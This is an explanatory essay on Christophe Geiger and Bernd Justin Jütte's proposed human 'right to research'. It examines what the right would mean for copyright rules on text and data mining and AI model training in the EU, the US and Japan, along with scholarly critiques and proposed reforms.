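# Christophe Geiger's "right to research" and what it would mean for machine learning

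## Background: how copyright affects data mining and model training

Two copyright scholars, Christophe Geiger and Bernd Justin Jütte, construct a "right to research" from human rights that international and European law already recognise. It would cover obtaining copyrighted material and using it to find new knowledge, and they argue that copyright law has to change to respect it. Much research now consists of using computers to analyse text and data in bulk, so the argument is also relevant to who may train an AI model on other people's work without permission.

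Geiger is professor of law at Luiss University in Rome, and Jütte is associate professor of intellectual property law at University College Dublin. Geiger and Jütte (2022) set out the argument in *Conceptualizing a 'Right to Research' and Its Implications for Copyright Law*, a July 2022 working paper that the *American University International Law Review* published in 2023. They wrote it as part of the Right to Research in International Copyright Law project, an international collaboration that began in 2021. American University's Program on Information Justice and Intellectual Property leads the project's group of academic advisers. The Arcadia Fund, a charity that requires free online publication for every grant, supports the project.

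Geiger and Jütte object that legislators have added a few exceptions for research and data mining but have never redesigned copyright with research in mind. They continue this argument in their edited volume *Enabling Access, Fostering Innovation* (2026), which collects twelve essays on how the EU should open up access to knowledge.

### Why mining and training involve copying

Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, pictures or sounds that an author chose, but not the facts and ideas they convey. Anyone who reads in a journal that a drug raises blood pressure may use that fact and tell others. Text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, is a way to find facts and patterns in more material than anyone could read. ALLEA (2026), the federation of European academies, calls it a core research method for that reason.

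Copyright affects data mining and model training because a computer has to copy a work to analyse it, and copyright lets the rightholder control copying. This control is very wide in the EU. *Directive 2001/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), known as the InfoSoc Directive, lets authors decide who may reproduce their works "by any means and in any form", including through indirect or temporary copies. Margoni and Kretschmer (2021), in *A deeper look into the EU Text and Data Mining exceptions*, note that under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice even eleven consecutive words can qualify for protection, and a copy in a computer's cache memory can count as a reproduction. They explain that the facts in an article are free, but nobody can mine them without copying the article, so protecting the container ends up protecting its content too.

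Suppose a university team wants a model to identify medical papers that report a drug's side effects. The team first downloads papers, and each download is a reproduction. Converting the files into plain text in a uniform format makes more copies, and storing the collection on a server makes a permanent copy. The training software then loads the texts into working memory, usually many times. Those copies last only moments, but the reproduction right also covers temporary copies.

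A trained model is different from the data used to train it. Margoni and Kretschmer use the example of a system that learns to tell cats from dogs. Training produces a file with a statistical abstraction of the pictures, and the system can then run without them. But the pictures have already been copied, and deleting the training data later doesn't undo the copying.

Collecting the papers can also involve a second right, the *sui generis* ("of its own kind") right that EU law gives the maker of a database. It rewards the investment in assembling the contents and does not depend on originality. The maker can forbid others to extract a substantial part of the contents. A miner who copies most of a table of temperature readings may therefore need permission from whoever compiled it, even if the table contains no author's expression.

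The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) on copyright in the Digital Single Market (the CDSM Directive) says that mining bare facts that no right protects needs no authorisation. Mining that involves reproducing protected works or extracting from a protected database does need authorisation, unless an exception applies. The preamble gives the example of reformatting, or "normalising", the data, which can involve such copying or extraction.

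### The EU's exceptions for research and mining

An exception, also called a "limitation", is a rule that lets people use a protected work without the rightholder's permission. EU law has a closed list of exceptions, and courts interpret it strictly. If a use is not on the list, the user needs a licence.

One item on the list covers some mining by accident. Under Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive, a temporary copy is exempt if

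- it is transient or incidental;
- it forms an integral and essential part of a technological process;
- its only purpose is to enable a transmission in a network or a lawful use of the work; and
- it has no independent economic significance.

The drafters had browsing and caching in mind. A program that holds each page in memory for an instant and then discards it might qualify for the exception. A team that keeps its collection to rerun the analysis next year needs another legal basis, because its copy is hardly transient.

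Until 2019 that mostly meant Article 5(3)(a) of the same directive, the general research exception. It allows use "for the sole purpose of illustration for teaching or scientific research", so long as the user names the source where possible and uses the work only as far as the non-commercial purpose justifies. The activity itself must be non-commercial, and the institution's legal form or funding is not decisive. The exception applies to communication to the public as well as copying, so it can cover sharing material with colleagues. But each member state decides whether to adopt it, so a researcher working across borders may find that it exists in one country but not another.

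In September 2016 the European Commission proposed a mandatory exception for data mining. Geiger (2021) recounts in *The Missing Goal-Scorers in the Artificial Intelligence Team* that the proposal benefited only research organisations, and that criticism during the parliamentary phase led legislators to include libraries, museums and archives, permit the storage of copies, and add a second exception open to everyone. According to Margoni and Kretschmer, the Dutch delegation proposed the second exception late in the process.

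Both exceptions use the CDSM Directive's definition of text and data mining (TDM), which covers any automated technique that analyses digital text and data to produce information, such as patterns, trends or correlations. Margoni and Kretschmer read this definition as broad enough to cover most machine learning, so in their view the exceptions regulate AI development as well as the mining of journals. The two exceptions apply under different conditions.

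| | Article 3 exception | Article 4 exception |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose |
| Access | Lawful access required | Lawful access required |
| Keeping copies | With appropriate security, for scientific research, including checking results | For as long as the mining requires |
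| Opt-out by the rightholder | Not possible | Possible |
| Contract terms that forbid mining | Unenforceable | No such rule |

A "research organisation" is a university, a research institute or another body whose primary goal is research, or education that includes research. It must also be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or pursue a public-interest mission that the state recognises. A hospital that does research can qualify. A body does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Universities may work with private partners and use their tools, but the university remains the beneficiary. "Scientific research" includes the humanities.

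Lawful access means that the miner already has legal access to the material, through a subscription, an open-access licence or because it is free to read online. Neither exception requires publishers to give access to anyone who lacks it. Under Article 3, however, the lawful-access requirement does not entitle rightholders to prohibit mining in their contract terms, as the Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz explains in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* (2019). They may still protect their servers, for instance by checking users' IP addresses, if the measures go no further than is needed for the system's security and integrity.

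Article 4 differs from Article 3 most in its opt-out. The Article 4 exception applies only if the rightholder has not "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner. For material that is publicly available online, the reservation must be machine-readable, and the preamble lists metadata and a website's terms and conditions as possible means. For other material, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough. A reservation has no effect on a university that relies on Article 3, but a company that wants to mine the same pages needs a licence unless another exception covers its use.

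Neither exception extends beyond copying and extraction, so a miner cannot use them to publish the collected texts. Nor do they provide for payment: the preamble tells member states not to compensate rightholders for mining under them, on the ground that an exception confined to research bodies does minimal harm. (That reasoning fits Article 3 more obviously than Article 4.)

EU law requires member states to provide legal protection against people who break technological protection measures, or digital locks, which are paywalls, copy controls and similar devices that restrict access to a work or its use. If a digital lock interferes with permitted mining and the rightholder does not voluntarily resolve the problem, the member state must take appropriate measures so that the rightholder gives the miner the means to benefit from the exception. The miner must already have legal access to the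 work.

Copyright exceptions must also satisfy the three-step test, which originates in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. A rule that let students download any textbook for free would presumably fail, since publishers normally exploit textbooks by selling them to students. Geiger points out that it is uncertain how the test applies to less obvious cases.

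### The United States and Japan

American law has no special provision for data mining, so miners must rely on fair use, an open standard under which a court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", which means roughly that it does something new with the work and does not merely replace it. In 2021 Geiger cited several scholars who argued that fair use covers mining, including Hugenholtz, who argued that it does so even when the miner works for profit.

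The law on model training is less settled at the end of 2026. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had built an AI search engine for lawyers. Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, with questions that drew on thousands of "headnotes", the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for its Westlaw database. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that this was not fair use because Ross aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. It was the first ruling by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

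It is unclear how far the ruling reaches. Ross's system only returned passages from existing judicial opinions rather than generating text, and the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Still, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in the pending AI lawsuits to test the reasoning almost immediately.

The biggest of those lawsuits is in New York, where authors and newspapers, including the *New York Times*, are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that in September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and that on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. He had not ruled by the middle of that month. Publishers' associations, record companies and unions of actors and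 screenwriters back the plaintiffs, while library associations and digital rights groups back the defendants. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, also lists the US government among the supporters of fair use.

In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which formally supports neither party, Sag (2026) argues that training is highly transformative and that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. He also allows that lawful access to the training material may matter "in appropriate circumstances" when assessing market harm. In the EU, a miner without lawful access falls outside both text and data mining exceptions. On Sag's account, an American developer in the same position could still argue fair use, though perhaps less strongly.

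Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act permits people to use a work if they do not aim to enjoy it or cause anyone else to enjoy it, unless the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner. Computing word statistics from a novel, for example, does not involve enjoying it in the way a reader does. Geiger notes that the provision also covers commercial mining. It has no opt-out like the one in Article 4.

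### What is in dispute

None of these rules mentions a right to research, and not everyone agrees that one exists. Geiger derives it mainly from the right to information, which he takes to include an active right to search existing sources. Other human rights scholars base it on different provisions and define it differently.

If a right to research exists, it might only require rightholders to tolerate copying by people who already have access to a work, or it might go much further and require publishers to give researchers access. Margoni and Kretschmer instead argue that extracting information from a work falls outside the proper scope of copyright, and that a properly designed system would therefore need no exception for it.

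It is also unclear whose training the right would protect. A hospital that trains a model on medical papers and a company that trains a commercial chatbot on the open web both begin by making copies. Geiger objected in 2021 that the rules neglected start-ups, journalists and researchers without an institution, so he clearly doesn't think that research happens only in universities. Even people who want broader exceptions disagree about whether a company's model training counts as research in the relevant sense, and whether the company should then have to pay.

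## The human rights argument and its critics

No binding human rights treaty mentions a right to research. Geiger and Jütte accept this, but they think the right is already implicit in others that the treaties do mention. In Geiger and Jütte's 2026 volume, Jütte describes it as a composite of recognised rights. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. International and European law protect the freedom to seek and receive information, the freedom of scientific research, and everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress.
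2. Nobody can fully exercise these rights without obtaining existing material and working with it, so together they protect research.
3. Much of that material is under copyright, which lets rightholders stop people from obtaining it or working with it.
4. Human rights law protects authors so that everyone can take part in culture and science, so copyright should not obstruct research more than authors' legitimate interests require.
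5. Therefore legislators must write copyright law, and courts must interpret it, in a way that leaves room for research.

Premise 1 just describes the treaties, and premise 3 follows from copyright's broad coverage of copying. Most of the disagreement is about whether the existing rights together amount to a right to research, whether copyright has the public purpose stated in premise 4, and what kind of obligation the "must" in the conclusion expresses.

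### The rights behind the right to research

Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948, gives everyone the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas". The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, repeats these words and binds the states that ratify it.

Geiger finds in this freedom both a passive freedom to receive existing information and an active right to search for information in existing sources. A government that bans a newspaper interferes with the passive freedom, while a law that lets journalists read a set of documents but forbids them to search it by computer interferes with the active right. Geiger's example is the Panama Papers, in which journalists exposed tax evasion by politicians and billionaires after running automated searches on more than a million offshore bank documents. Flynn, Geiger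 and colleagues (2020) apply the same reasoning to copyright in *Implementing User Rights for Research in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that banning the copies that mining requires limits the right to research, because it keeps researchers from the facts and ideas in the works.

The European texts support the active right less clearly. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (the EU Charter) refer to a freedom "to receive and impart information". Neither contains the word "seek", and these are the provisions that European courts apply. Even without that word, Article 10 can sometimes entitle people to information that the state holds, as the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg held in *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016). But in that case a human rights group wanted police records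 about public defenders, which is quite different from a researcher wanting to use a publisher's database.

Article 13 of the EU Charter is more direct: "The arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint." Taken literally, that would make any copyright restriction on research suspect. However, the official explanation, which the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency reproduces in its *Article 13*, derives this freedom mainly from freedom of thought and expression and allows states to limit it on the same grounds. Article 13 therefore gives the human rights argument less independent support than its wording suggests.

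The law professor Jean-Christophe Galloux argues that Article 13 includes access to the means that research requires. If he is right, Geiger and Jütte's argument would be much stronger, but there are few judgments to test this reading against. Kosta and Müller-Elmau (2026) note that scholars, EU institutions and courts long gave little or no attention to academic freedom under Article 13.

Article 27(1) of the Universal Declaration also gives everyone a right to science, described as the right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Yu (2025), in *The Complex Interplay Between Intellectual Property and the Right to Science*, recounts that the drafters had deleted "benefits" and that the Cuban delegate, Guy Pérez Cisneros, had the idea restored, arguing that not everyone was gifted enough to contribute to science. The 1948 right therefore covered both taking part in science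 and benefiting from it.

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) changed the wording to a right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications", in Article 15(1)(b), and put the freedom of research in a separate paragraph. The international lawyer Samantha Besson calls the resulting distinction between active scientists and passive beneficiaries misleading. The distinction matters a lot for machine learning, because if the right to science only means enjoying the results, it might entitle someone to receive a vaccine but hardly to data-mine medical journals.

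The UN committee that interprets the covenant took the broader view in its General Comment 25 of April 2020. Yu reports that the committee counts "citizen science" by ordinary people as doing science and scientific knowledge itself as one of the benefits. It also wants states to balance intellectual property against the open sharing of scientific knowledge. Yu thinks this makes it much easier to find a human rights basis for the right to research. But the committee's comments do not bind courts, and the EU is not a party to the covenant.

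Geiger and Jütte also draw on other rights, including the rights to education and to vote and the freedom to conduct a business. Their *Copyright as an Access Right* (2024) treats freedom of expression as the foundation and uses the freedom of the sciences and the right to education to specify when people need access. Business freedom supports the argument only "to a certain extent".

Geiger and Jütte's argument from the EU's aims is weaker. Article 3(3) of the Treaty on European Union commits the Union to sustainable development and to promoting "scientific and technological advance", and in their volume Jütte infers that the EU should remove copyright barriers to research. Article 3 gives legislators a reason to care about research, but researchers cannot enforce its aims as rights, and it does not specify which copyright rules to adopt. A publisher could also reply that strong copyright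 promotes scientific advance by funding journals.

### Does copyright exist to serve access?

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration protects both the public's participation in culture and science (27(1)) and the "moral and material interests" of authors (27(2)). In *Taking the Right to Culture Seriously* (2016), Geiger concludes that access to culture is one of the main goals of copyright, perhaps the ultimate one. On this view, the law protects authors to enable cultural development, and copyright should work more as a right to grant access than as a right to refuse it. Geiger thinks people should get access on fair conditions, though not necessarily for free. This would also shift the burden of proof, because legislators would have to justify each extension of copyright with evidence, whereas until now they have had to justify each limitation.

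The order of the two paragraphs gives this reading only weak support. Everyone's participation comes first and authors' interests come second, but nothing in the wording makes either paragraph subordinate to the other. Yu quotes the UN committee's view that the corresponding parts of the 1966 covenant are "mutually reinforcing and reciprocally limitative", which would mean that participation doesn't automatically take priority.

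The drafting history also supports both sides. Yu cites the human rights scholar Audrey Chapman, who found that the drafters saw authors' rights as essential preconditions for cultural freedom and scientific progress. That supports Geiger's claim that these rights have a social purpose, but it also helps rightholders. In *Impact of IP Regimes on the Right to Science and Culture*, Columbia Law School's Kernochan Center argues on their side that culture cannot flourish without authors' works, and that ranking freedom of expression above authors' rights contradicts the principle that all human rights are indivisible.

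This is a good objection to ranking the rights, but Geiger and Jütte don't need to rank them. They need only claim that authors' interests do not justify control over every use. If a linguist mines ten thousand novels and publishes a table of word frequencies, no reader will buy the table in place of a novel, so the novelists lose little.

Another reply is that many copyrights belong to people who are not authors. Farida Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on cultural rights, stressed in her 2014 report *Copyright policy and the right to science and culture* that protecting authorship is different from protecting copyright. When a chemist signs over the copyright in an article to a journal's owner, the chemist, not the owner, is still the author, so it is doubtful that Article 27(2) protects the owner's subscription income.

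That reply works at the UN level but not in the EU. Article 17(2) of the EU Charter reads, in full, "Intellectual property shall be protected." It is part of the right to property, which protects companies as well as authors, and it mentions no public purpose.

In a 2023 book chapter, Geiger and Jütte proposed that the EU write an explicit right to research into the Charter, as a precondition for protecting creators' moral and material interests. They present this as mirroring the way international human rights law justifies copyright. It would arguably go further, because one right can limit another without being a precondition for it. If the Charter already contains a right to research, the reason to amend it is presumably that courts and legislators can easily ignore an implicit right.

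### Other versions of the right

Other scholars defend a right to research on different grounds. Samtani (2023), in *Developing a Human Right to Research in International Law*, begins with a definition from social anthropology, in which research is the pursuit of what is not yet known. Samtani locates the right in the core UN human rights covenants and sets out what states would have to do to respect it. A right with this basis could apply far beyond Europe, and the definition covers amateur historians as well as laboratories.

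In *Reforming Copyright or Toward Another Science?*, which covers only scholarly publishing, Beiter (2022) derives the right to research from the right to science. Beiter finds current interpretations of the right to science flawed and reinterprets it around "adequacy for science". The conclusions are more radical than Geiger and Jütte's. Beiter proposes some copyright reforms in the meantime, but thinks science may eventually have to "move beyond" copyright altogether, and questions whether commercial publishers should keep their role. Beiter (2023) describes a remedy that would demote copyright's economic rights and strengthen its moral ones, such as the right to be named as the author, so that scientists can still build a reputation.

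The choice of basis affects who benefits. Freedom of information belongs to everyone and isn't limited to scientific works, so it can easily cover an investigative journalist. The right to science fits a biologist better, and offers a stronger reason to treat scientific publications differently from other copyrighted works.

Yu, who credits Geiger with suggesting the question, advises supporters to use several rights at once rather than choose one, partly because relying only on civil and political rights would repeat the past neglect of economic, social and cultural ones. But Yu also warns that creating many new human rights without international consensus could harm human rights protection in general. This concern applies somewhat to Geiger and Jütte's composite method, because a lawyer could use it to assemble many other rights.

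The phrase "right to research" is also ambiguous. In *Two Senses of a Right to Research*, a column for the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, the education scholar John Willinsky distinguishes a right to *do* research from a right to *access* it. Data mining belongs to the first. It doesn't communicate the original works to the public or harm their market, so an ordinary copyright exception can accommodate it. A right to access research is harder to fit into existing law, and Willinsky proposes a special licence that would make research publications open to everyone while compensating publishers.

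Geiger and Jütte want both a right to do research and a right of access. Willinsky's access claim depends on the type of work, so it would open a journal article to anyone, whatever their purpose, while theirs depends on the research purpose and could help a literary scholar who needs access to novels. Freedom of information readily supports the right to do research because it bars the state from interfering. Access requires someone else to provide something, and a freedom from interference doesn't obviously create that duty.

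### Would a court enforce it?

Jonathan Renaux, a constitutional law researcher in Brussels and a policy adviser at the European Parliament, is sympathetic to the argument. In Geiger and Jütte's volume, he agrees that existing rights offer grounds for protecting access to knowledge, but calls that protection "fragmented and indirect". The Strasbourg court gives academic researchers strong protection mainly when they act as public watchdogs, not for sharing knowledge in general. A political scientist investigating corruption is therefore better protected than a chemist looking for patterns in papers on catalysts.

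The same court has also tended to side with rightholders. Ducoulombier, in the same 2016 collection as Geiger, finds its judgments particularly protective of intellectual property, even though it talks of balancing. In *Ashby Donald v. France* (2013), the court accepted that convicting three people for publishing fashion photographs without permission interfered with their freedom of expression, but upheld the convictions. Ducoulombier partly attributes this pattern to the subject matter, since none of the cases involved political expression, which the court protects most strongly. A case about medical research might go better for the researchers, though this is speculative.

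Senftleben, Szkalej and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards a European Research Freedom Act* that EU law must strike a fair balance between copyright, as property, and the freedoms of expression, information and the sciences. In three judgments of 29 July 2019, the EU's Court of Justice explained how far judges may adjust that balance.

In *Funke Medien*, the German government sued a German newspaper under copyright law for publishing confidential military reports on Afghanistan. In *Spiegel Online*, a politician objected to a news site publishing an old manuscript. *Pelham* concerned two seconds of rhythm that a music producer had sampled from a Kraftwerk recording.

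The Court gave users some protection in each case. In the two press cases, it held that copyright exceptions confer rights on users and that national courts must interpret them consistently with the EU Charter. It also held that the Charter does not make intellectual property inviolable. In *Pelham*, it interpreted the exclusive right itself in light of the freedom of the arts, and concluded that a sample does not reproduce the recording if it has been modified so that listeners cannot recognise it.

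But the Court refused to let anyone add to the InfoSoc Directive's list of exceptions. It reasoned that the directive already contains the mechanisms for balancing copyright against other fundamental rights, and that further exceptions would undermine harmonisation and legal certainty. This is a serious problem for any version of the right to research that is meant to bind courts directly. For example, a historian in a country that never adopted the optional research exception could not rely on a right to research to share scanned newspapers with colleagues if no other exception applied.

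The right could still guide how courts interpret existing exceptions. The research exception, for instance, covers "illustration for teaching or scientific research". The Amsterdam law professor Martin Senftleben points out in Geiger and Jütte's volume that member states disagree about whether "illustration" restricts research or only teaching. A court could prefer the wider reading because research is a fundamental right. But it could reach the same result by citing Articles 11 and 13 of the Charter, so it's unclear how much the composite right adds.

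The human rights argument is more useful in debates about legislation. The Charter binds the EU's legislators, and the Court can annul a directive that violates it. Poland challenged the CDSM Directive's rule on filtering uploads to online platforms as a breach of freedom of expression, but the Court upheld the rule in 2022 because it contained enough safeguards. A similar challenge based on research would have to show that the existing exceptions are so narrow that they violate the Charter. That would be difficult now that the EU has made two mining exceptions mandatory. Even if the exceptions comply with the Charter, Geiger and Jütte give legislators a principled reason to do more than it strictly requires.

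Renaux suggests that the argument could gain legal force if the EU Treaties included a "fifth freedom" for research, innovation and education, next to the free movement of goods, services, people and capital. The former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta had proposed this freedom in 2024. When a member state restricts one of the existing freedoms, the Court checks the state's justification against the Charter. It did so in 2020, when it found that Hungary had broken EU law by requiring foreign universities to teach in their home countries as well. According to *Academic freedom in Europe*, that dispute, over the Central European University, was the first in which the Court engaged with Article 13's protection of academic freedom.

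A fifth freedom would bring more national restrictions on knowledge under the same kind of review, but it would help less against restrictions that come from the EU's own copyright directives. Like the proposed Charter amendment, it would require every member state to agree.

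## What the right would demand of copyright

Courts and ordinary EU legislation could deliver most of what Geiger and Jütte want without a treaty change. Their mildest demand is that judges read the existing exceptions generously. They also want legislators to make the exceptions that matter for research mandatory and uniform across the EU, and to stop contracts and digital locks from overriding them. Their most ambitious demand is for positive access obligations, which would require rightholders to provide access to their works.

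### Making the exceptions work

The EU's Court of Justice has already moved some way towards interpreting copyright exceptions generously. In *Infopaq* (2009) it treated exceptions as departures from a general rule and read them strictly. Two years later, in a case about pubs that showed football using foreign decoder cards, it held that courts must interpret an exception so that it remains effective. Geiger and Jütte would go further and let anyone who has lawfully obtained a work for one purpose use it under any exception, unless this harms the rightholder disproportionately. A lecturer could then show a class a clip from a streaming service whose terms allow only personal use, if there were no other lawful way to get the film.

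Interpreting exceptions generously doesn't help where a country never adopted one. Even the countries that have the general research exception differ on who benefits, which works it covers and whether users must pay, as Senftleben and colleagues report. In EU law, the research exception for protected databases allows extraction but not sharing with the public, and the directive on computer programs has no general research exception. If a German team extracts protected data and sends it to partners in Portugal and Sweden, the partners might count as a "public", and the team would then need permission for each protected element. A mandatory exception that covered sharing would remove the need for that permission.

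Contracts can override copyright exceptions. The CDSM Directive protects the exceptions for scientific text and data mining, digital teaching and the preservation of cultural heritage from contrary contract terms, but it doesn't protect the general research exception, so a database licence can forbid research that the exception would permit. Geiger and Jütte would extend the protection to every exception grounded in fundamental rights. They would also apply it to implicit restrictions, such as a licence that allows private use and doesn't mention research.

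Digital locks raise a similar problem. Member states must intervene when a lock blocks the research exception, as they must for the mining exception, but Geiger and Jütte complain that states have largely failed to set up effective procedures. Contract terms also override this safeguard when a publisher supplies the work online, which is how universities get most of their journals.

### The duty to give access

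All of these changes would help only people who already have the work. A teacher entitled to show an extract from a film still has to get hold of the film. Geiger and Jütte addressed this problem in a June 2024 study written for COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, and Knowledge Rights 21, a programme of the international library federation's foundation. COMMUNIA published the study, and a journal version followed that September. Libraries would gain a lot from the proposed duty, so the sponsors were not neutral, though Geiger and Jütte present the views as their own.

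Geiger and Jütte (2025), in *Synallagmatic Copyright*, see copyright as a bargain in which society gives authors exclusive rights and in return gets access to their works for purposes such as learning. A synallagmatic contract is one in which each side owes something to the other. They think the bargain has become lopsided because a rightholder can get an injunction or make a platform remove a file, while a researcher who cannot use an exception has few practical remedies. They therefore argue that rightholders should owe duties as well.

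The bargain is a metaphor, and a publisher could reply that it already keeps its side by publishing the work and eventually losing the copyright. Geiger and Jütte's better argument is that a right to use a work is useless without access to it. They cite *Eugen Ulmer* (2014), in which the Court of Justice held that libraries entitled to show works on reading terminals could also digitise them, since the exception would otherwise be ineffective. But those works were already in the libraries' collections, and requiring a publisher to supply a work would go considerably further than letting a library scan its own copy.

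In the 2024 article, Geiger and Jütte describe two situations in which the duty would arise. If a user is already entitled to use a work but lacks a usable copy, the rightholder would have to supply one in a suitable format. If the user has no lawful access, the rightholder would have to offer a licence.

Geiger and Jütte reject a general duty to license, which they find hard to defend even on human rights grounds. Someone would have to assess each request on its facts, and a duty would normally arise only if the rightholder already offers the work to others in the same or a similar form. The rightholder would still receive an appropriate return and be protected from excessive transaction costs. So a newspaper company that sells its digital archive to banks could not simply refuse to deal with a university. A company that had never digitised its archive would usually not have to, although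 Geiger and Jütte would ask more of rightholders when a work is no longer on sale.

The November 2025 essay goes further. The duty applies when access is "essential" for education or research, and Geiger and Jütte let the user (a teacher, a researcher or an institution such as a library) decide what is essential. They reject competition law's test, under which a dominant company may have to license something only if others cannot enter a market without it. They also want a presumption that educators and researchers attached to institutions have a right to access.

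The presumption makes some sense, since a judge is badly placed to decide whether a historian needs a particular trade journal from the 1930s. However, almost any researcher can sincerely call a source essential, and Geiger and Jütte don't explain what a publisher would have to prove to rebut the presumption. The limits from 2024 would therefore have to be the main restraint on the right. The presumption also leaves out independent researchers, which is odd for a right that rests largely on everyone's freedom of information.

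Geiger and Jütte want access to be paid for on "fair and reasonable terms", comparable to those in patent law. A company whose patent is essential to a technical standard, such as one for mobile phones, has to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, typically because it promised to do so when a standards body adopted its technology. Publishers have made no similar promise. In 2024 Geiger and Jütte doubted that FRAND-style licensing would transfer easily to copyright, partly because it depends on standards bodies.

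A closer precedent is the EU rule that a broadcaster with exclusive rights to an event of high public interest must give other broadcasters access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. That rule serves the public's right to information, but it covers a few major events rather than millions of articles.

Someone would still have to decide what price is reasonable. Geiger and Jütte propose an independent EU regulator that would take complaints, mediate, study the market and, if mediation failed, issue binding decisions. The regulator is important because a library without the money for a subscription probably cannot afford to sue over its price.

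### The general research exemption

Senftleben and colleagues propose a less drastic change, a single open-ended exemption for scientific research. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, makes a very similar proposal in an opinion that Geiger co-wrote, *An EU Copyright Framework for Research* (Sganga, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). Both would amend the general research exception as follows.

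| | Current exception | Senftleben and colleagues | Sganga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption by member states | Optional | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| "Illustration" requirement | May restrict research | Restricts only teaching | Restricts only teaching |
| Commercial purpose | Excluded | Allowed, for example if the organisation is non-profit | Allowed if the use passes the three-step test |
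| Sharing copies | Possible | With the public | Within the research group |
| Computer programs | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| "Special case" in the three-step test | Uncertain | Always satisfied | Always satisfied |
| Contract terms against research | May be enforceable | Unenforceable | Unenforceable |
| Digital locks | Online contracts prevail | Researchers may break the lock if the rightholder doesn't help | Locks must not hinder the exception |

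The change on commercial purpose matters because researchers often can't predict what their work will lead to. A university team may rely on the exception in good faith, and two years later the university's technology office may license the results to a company. If the exception depends on the organisation's status instead, the licence doesn't make it doubtful that the earlier copying was lawful.

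Senftleben and colleagues would let every partner in an international project rely on one partner's subscription for access. They also suggest allowing access without a subscription where there is a strong public interest. EU law already gives researchers access to online platforms' data to study systemic risks, but Senftleben and colleagues want a broader test that leaves room for curiosity-driven work. Researchers would still have to show a strong public interest, whereas Geiger and Jütte would presume the right.

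The Society's summary of its proposals contains no duty to give access, even though Geiger is one of the authors. The Society lists a secondary publication right first, because it thinks this may be the quickest and most realistic reform. Such a right lets authors make their articles free to read online after a journal publishes them, whatever their contract says. Six member states have one. Germany makes authors wait a year, while Bulgaria has no waiting period. This right would open up many articles without forcing publishers to do business with anyone, but it would not help a historian who needs a newspaper archive.

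### What researchers and publishers told the Commission

The main evidence that researchers need these reforms is a 2023 survey for the European Commission, answered by 962 researchers, 583 research organisations and 128 scientific publishers. Senftleben and colleagues report that of the 500 organisations that gave a view on an open-ended research clause, 47.8% were strongly in favour and 33.6% rather in favour. Missing subscriptions were a significant barrier for 80% of the 635 respondents to a question about access, and 59.6% of 473 researchers had been unable to reach material because of a paywall or similar barrier.

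Among commercial publishers, by contrast, 75.7% would not support the clause at all, and 10.8% would rather reject it. The sample was small. Only 36 to 39 commercial publishers answered the related questions for which the number of respondents can be worked out from the article. Most publishers that belong to universities or cultural institutions supported stronger research exceptions, but there were only about seven of them.

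The survey was voluntary, and people who had struggled with paywalls had more reason to answer it. It is therefore good evidence that the problem exists and that the two sides disagree, but weak evidence of how common the problem is across Europe. Universities' support for a permission that would cost them nothing is also unsurprising. Four of the five people who wrote the Society's opinion worked on the study that contains the survey, and three of those four also co-wrote the exemption proposal, so these sources are not independent.

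The answers also don't fit the proposed remedy very well. The 80% figure concerns missing subscriptions, and an exemption for copying and sharing wouldn't by itself give anyone a subscription. Access duties would help more, but so would larger library budgets. The exemption better fits the finding that 39.7% of 297 organisations said their researchers at least somewhat frequently avoided using protected material in projects with industry because they feared the exceptions would no longer apply.

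### The publishers' case

Publishers have serious reasons to object. According to Sganga and colleagues, publishers worry that free versions of articles would reduce the return on their spending on peer review, editing and typesetting, so they would invest less and quality would fall. The worry is about secondary publication, but it applies at least as strongly to a duty to give access.

The licensing objection is stronger still. Data mining may cost novelists little, but researchers are the market for a chemistry journal. An exception for research could therefore conflict with the journal's normal exploitation, which the three-step test forbids. A duty to deal would also take away a publisher's choice of customers and some of its control over prices, and Geiger and Jütte accept that this is a significant limit on property. Universities also have other options, since Senftleben and colleagues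 themselves advise researchers who want to escape subscriptions to consider other ways of publishing.

A publisher that unlocks its database for a hundred universities also has to trust all of them to keep the copies safe, because one leak could put the whole collection online. In the survey, 30 commercial publishers, or 78.9% of those who answered, had serious concerns about changing the rule that lets digital locks override the research exception.

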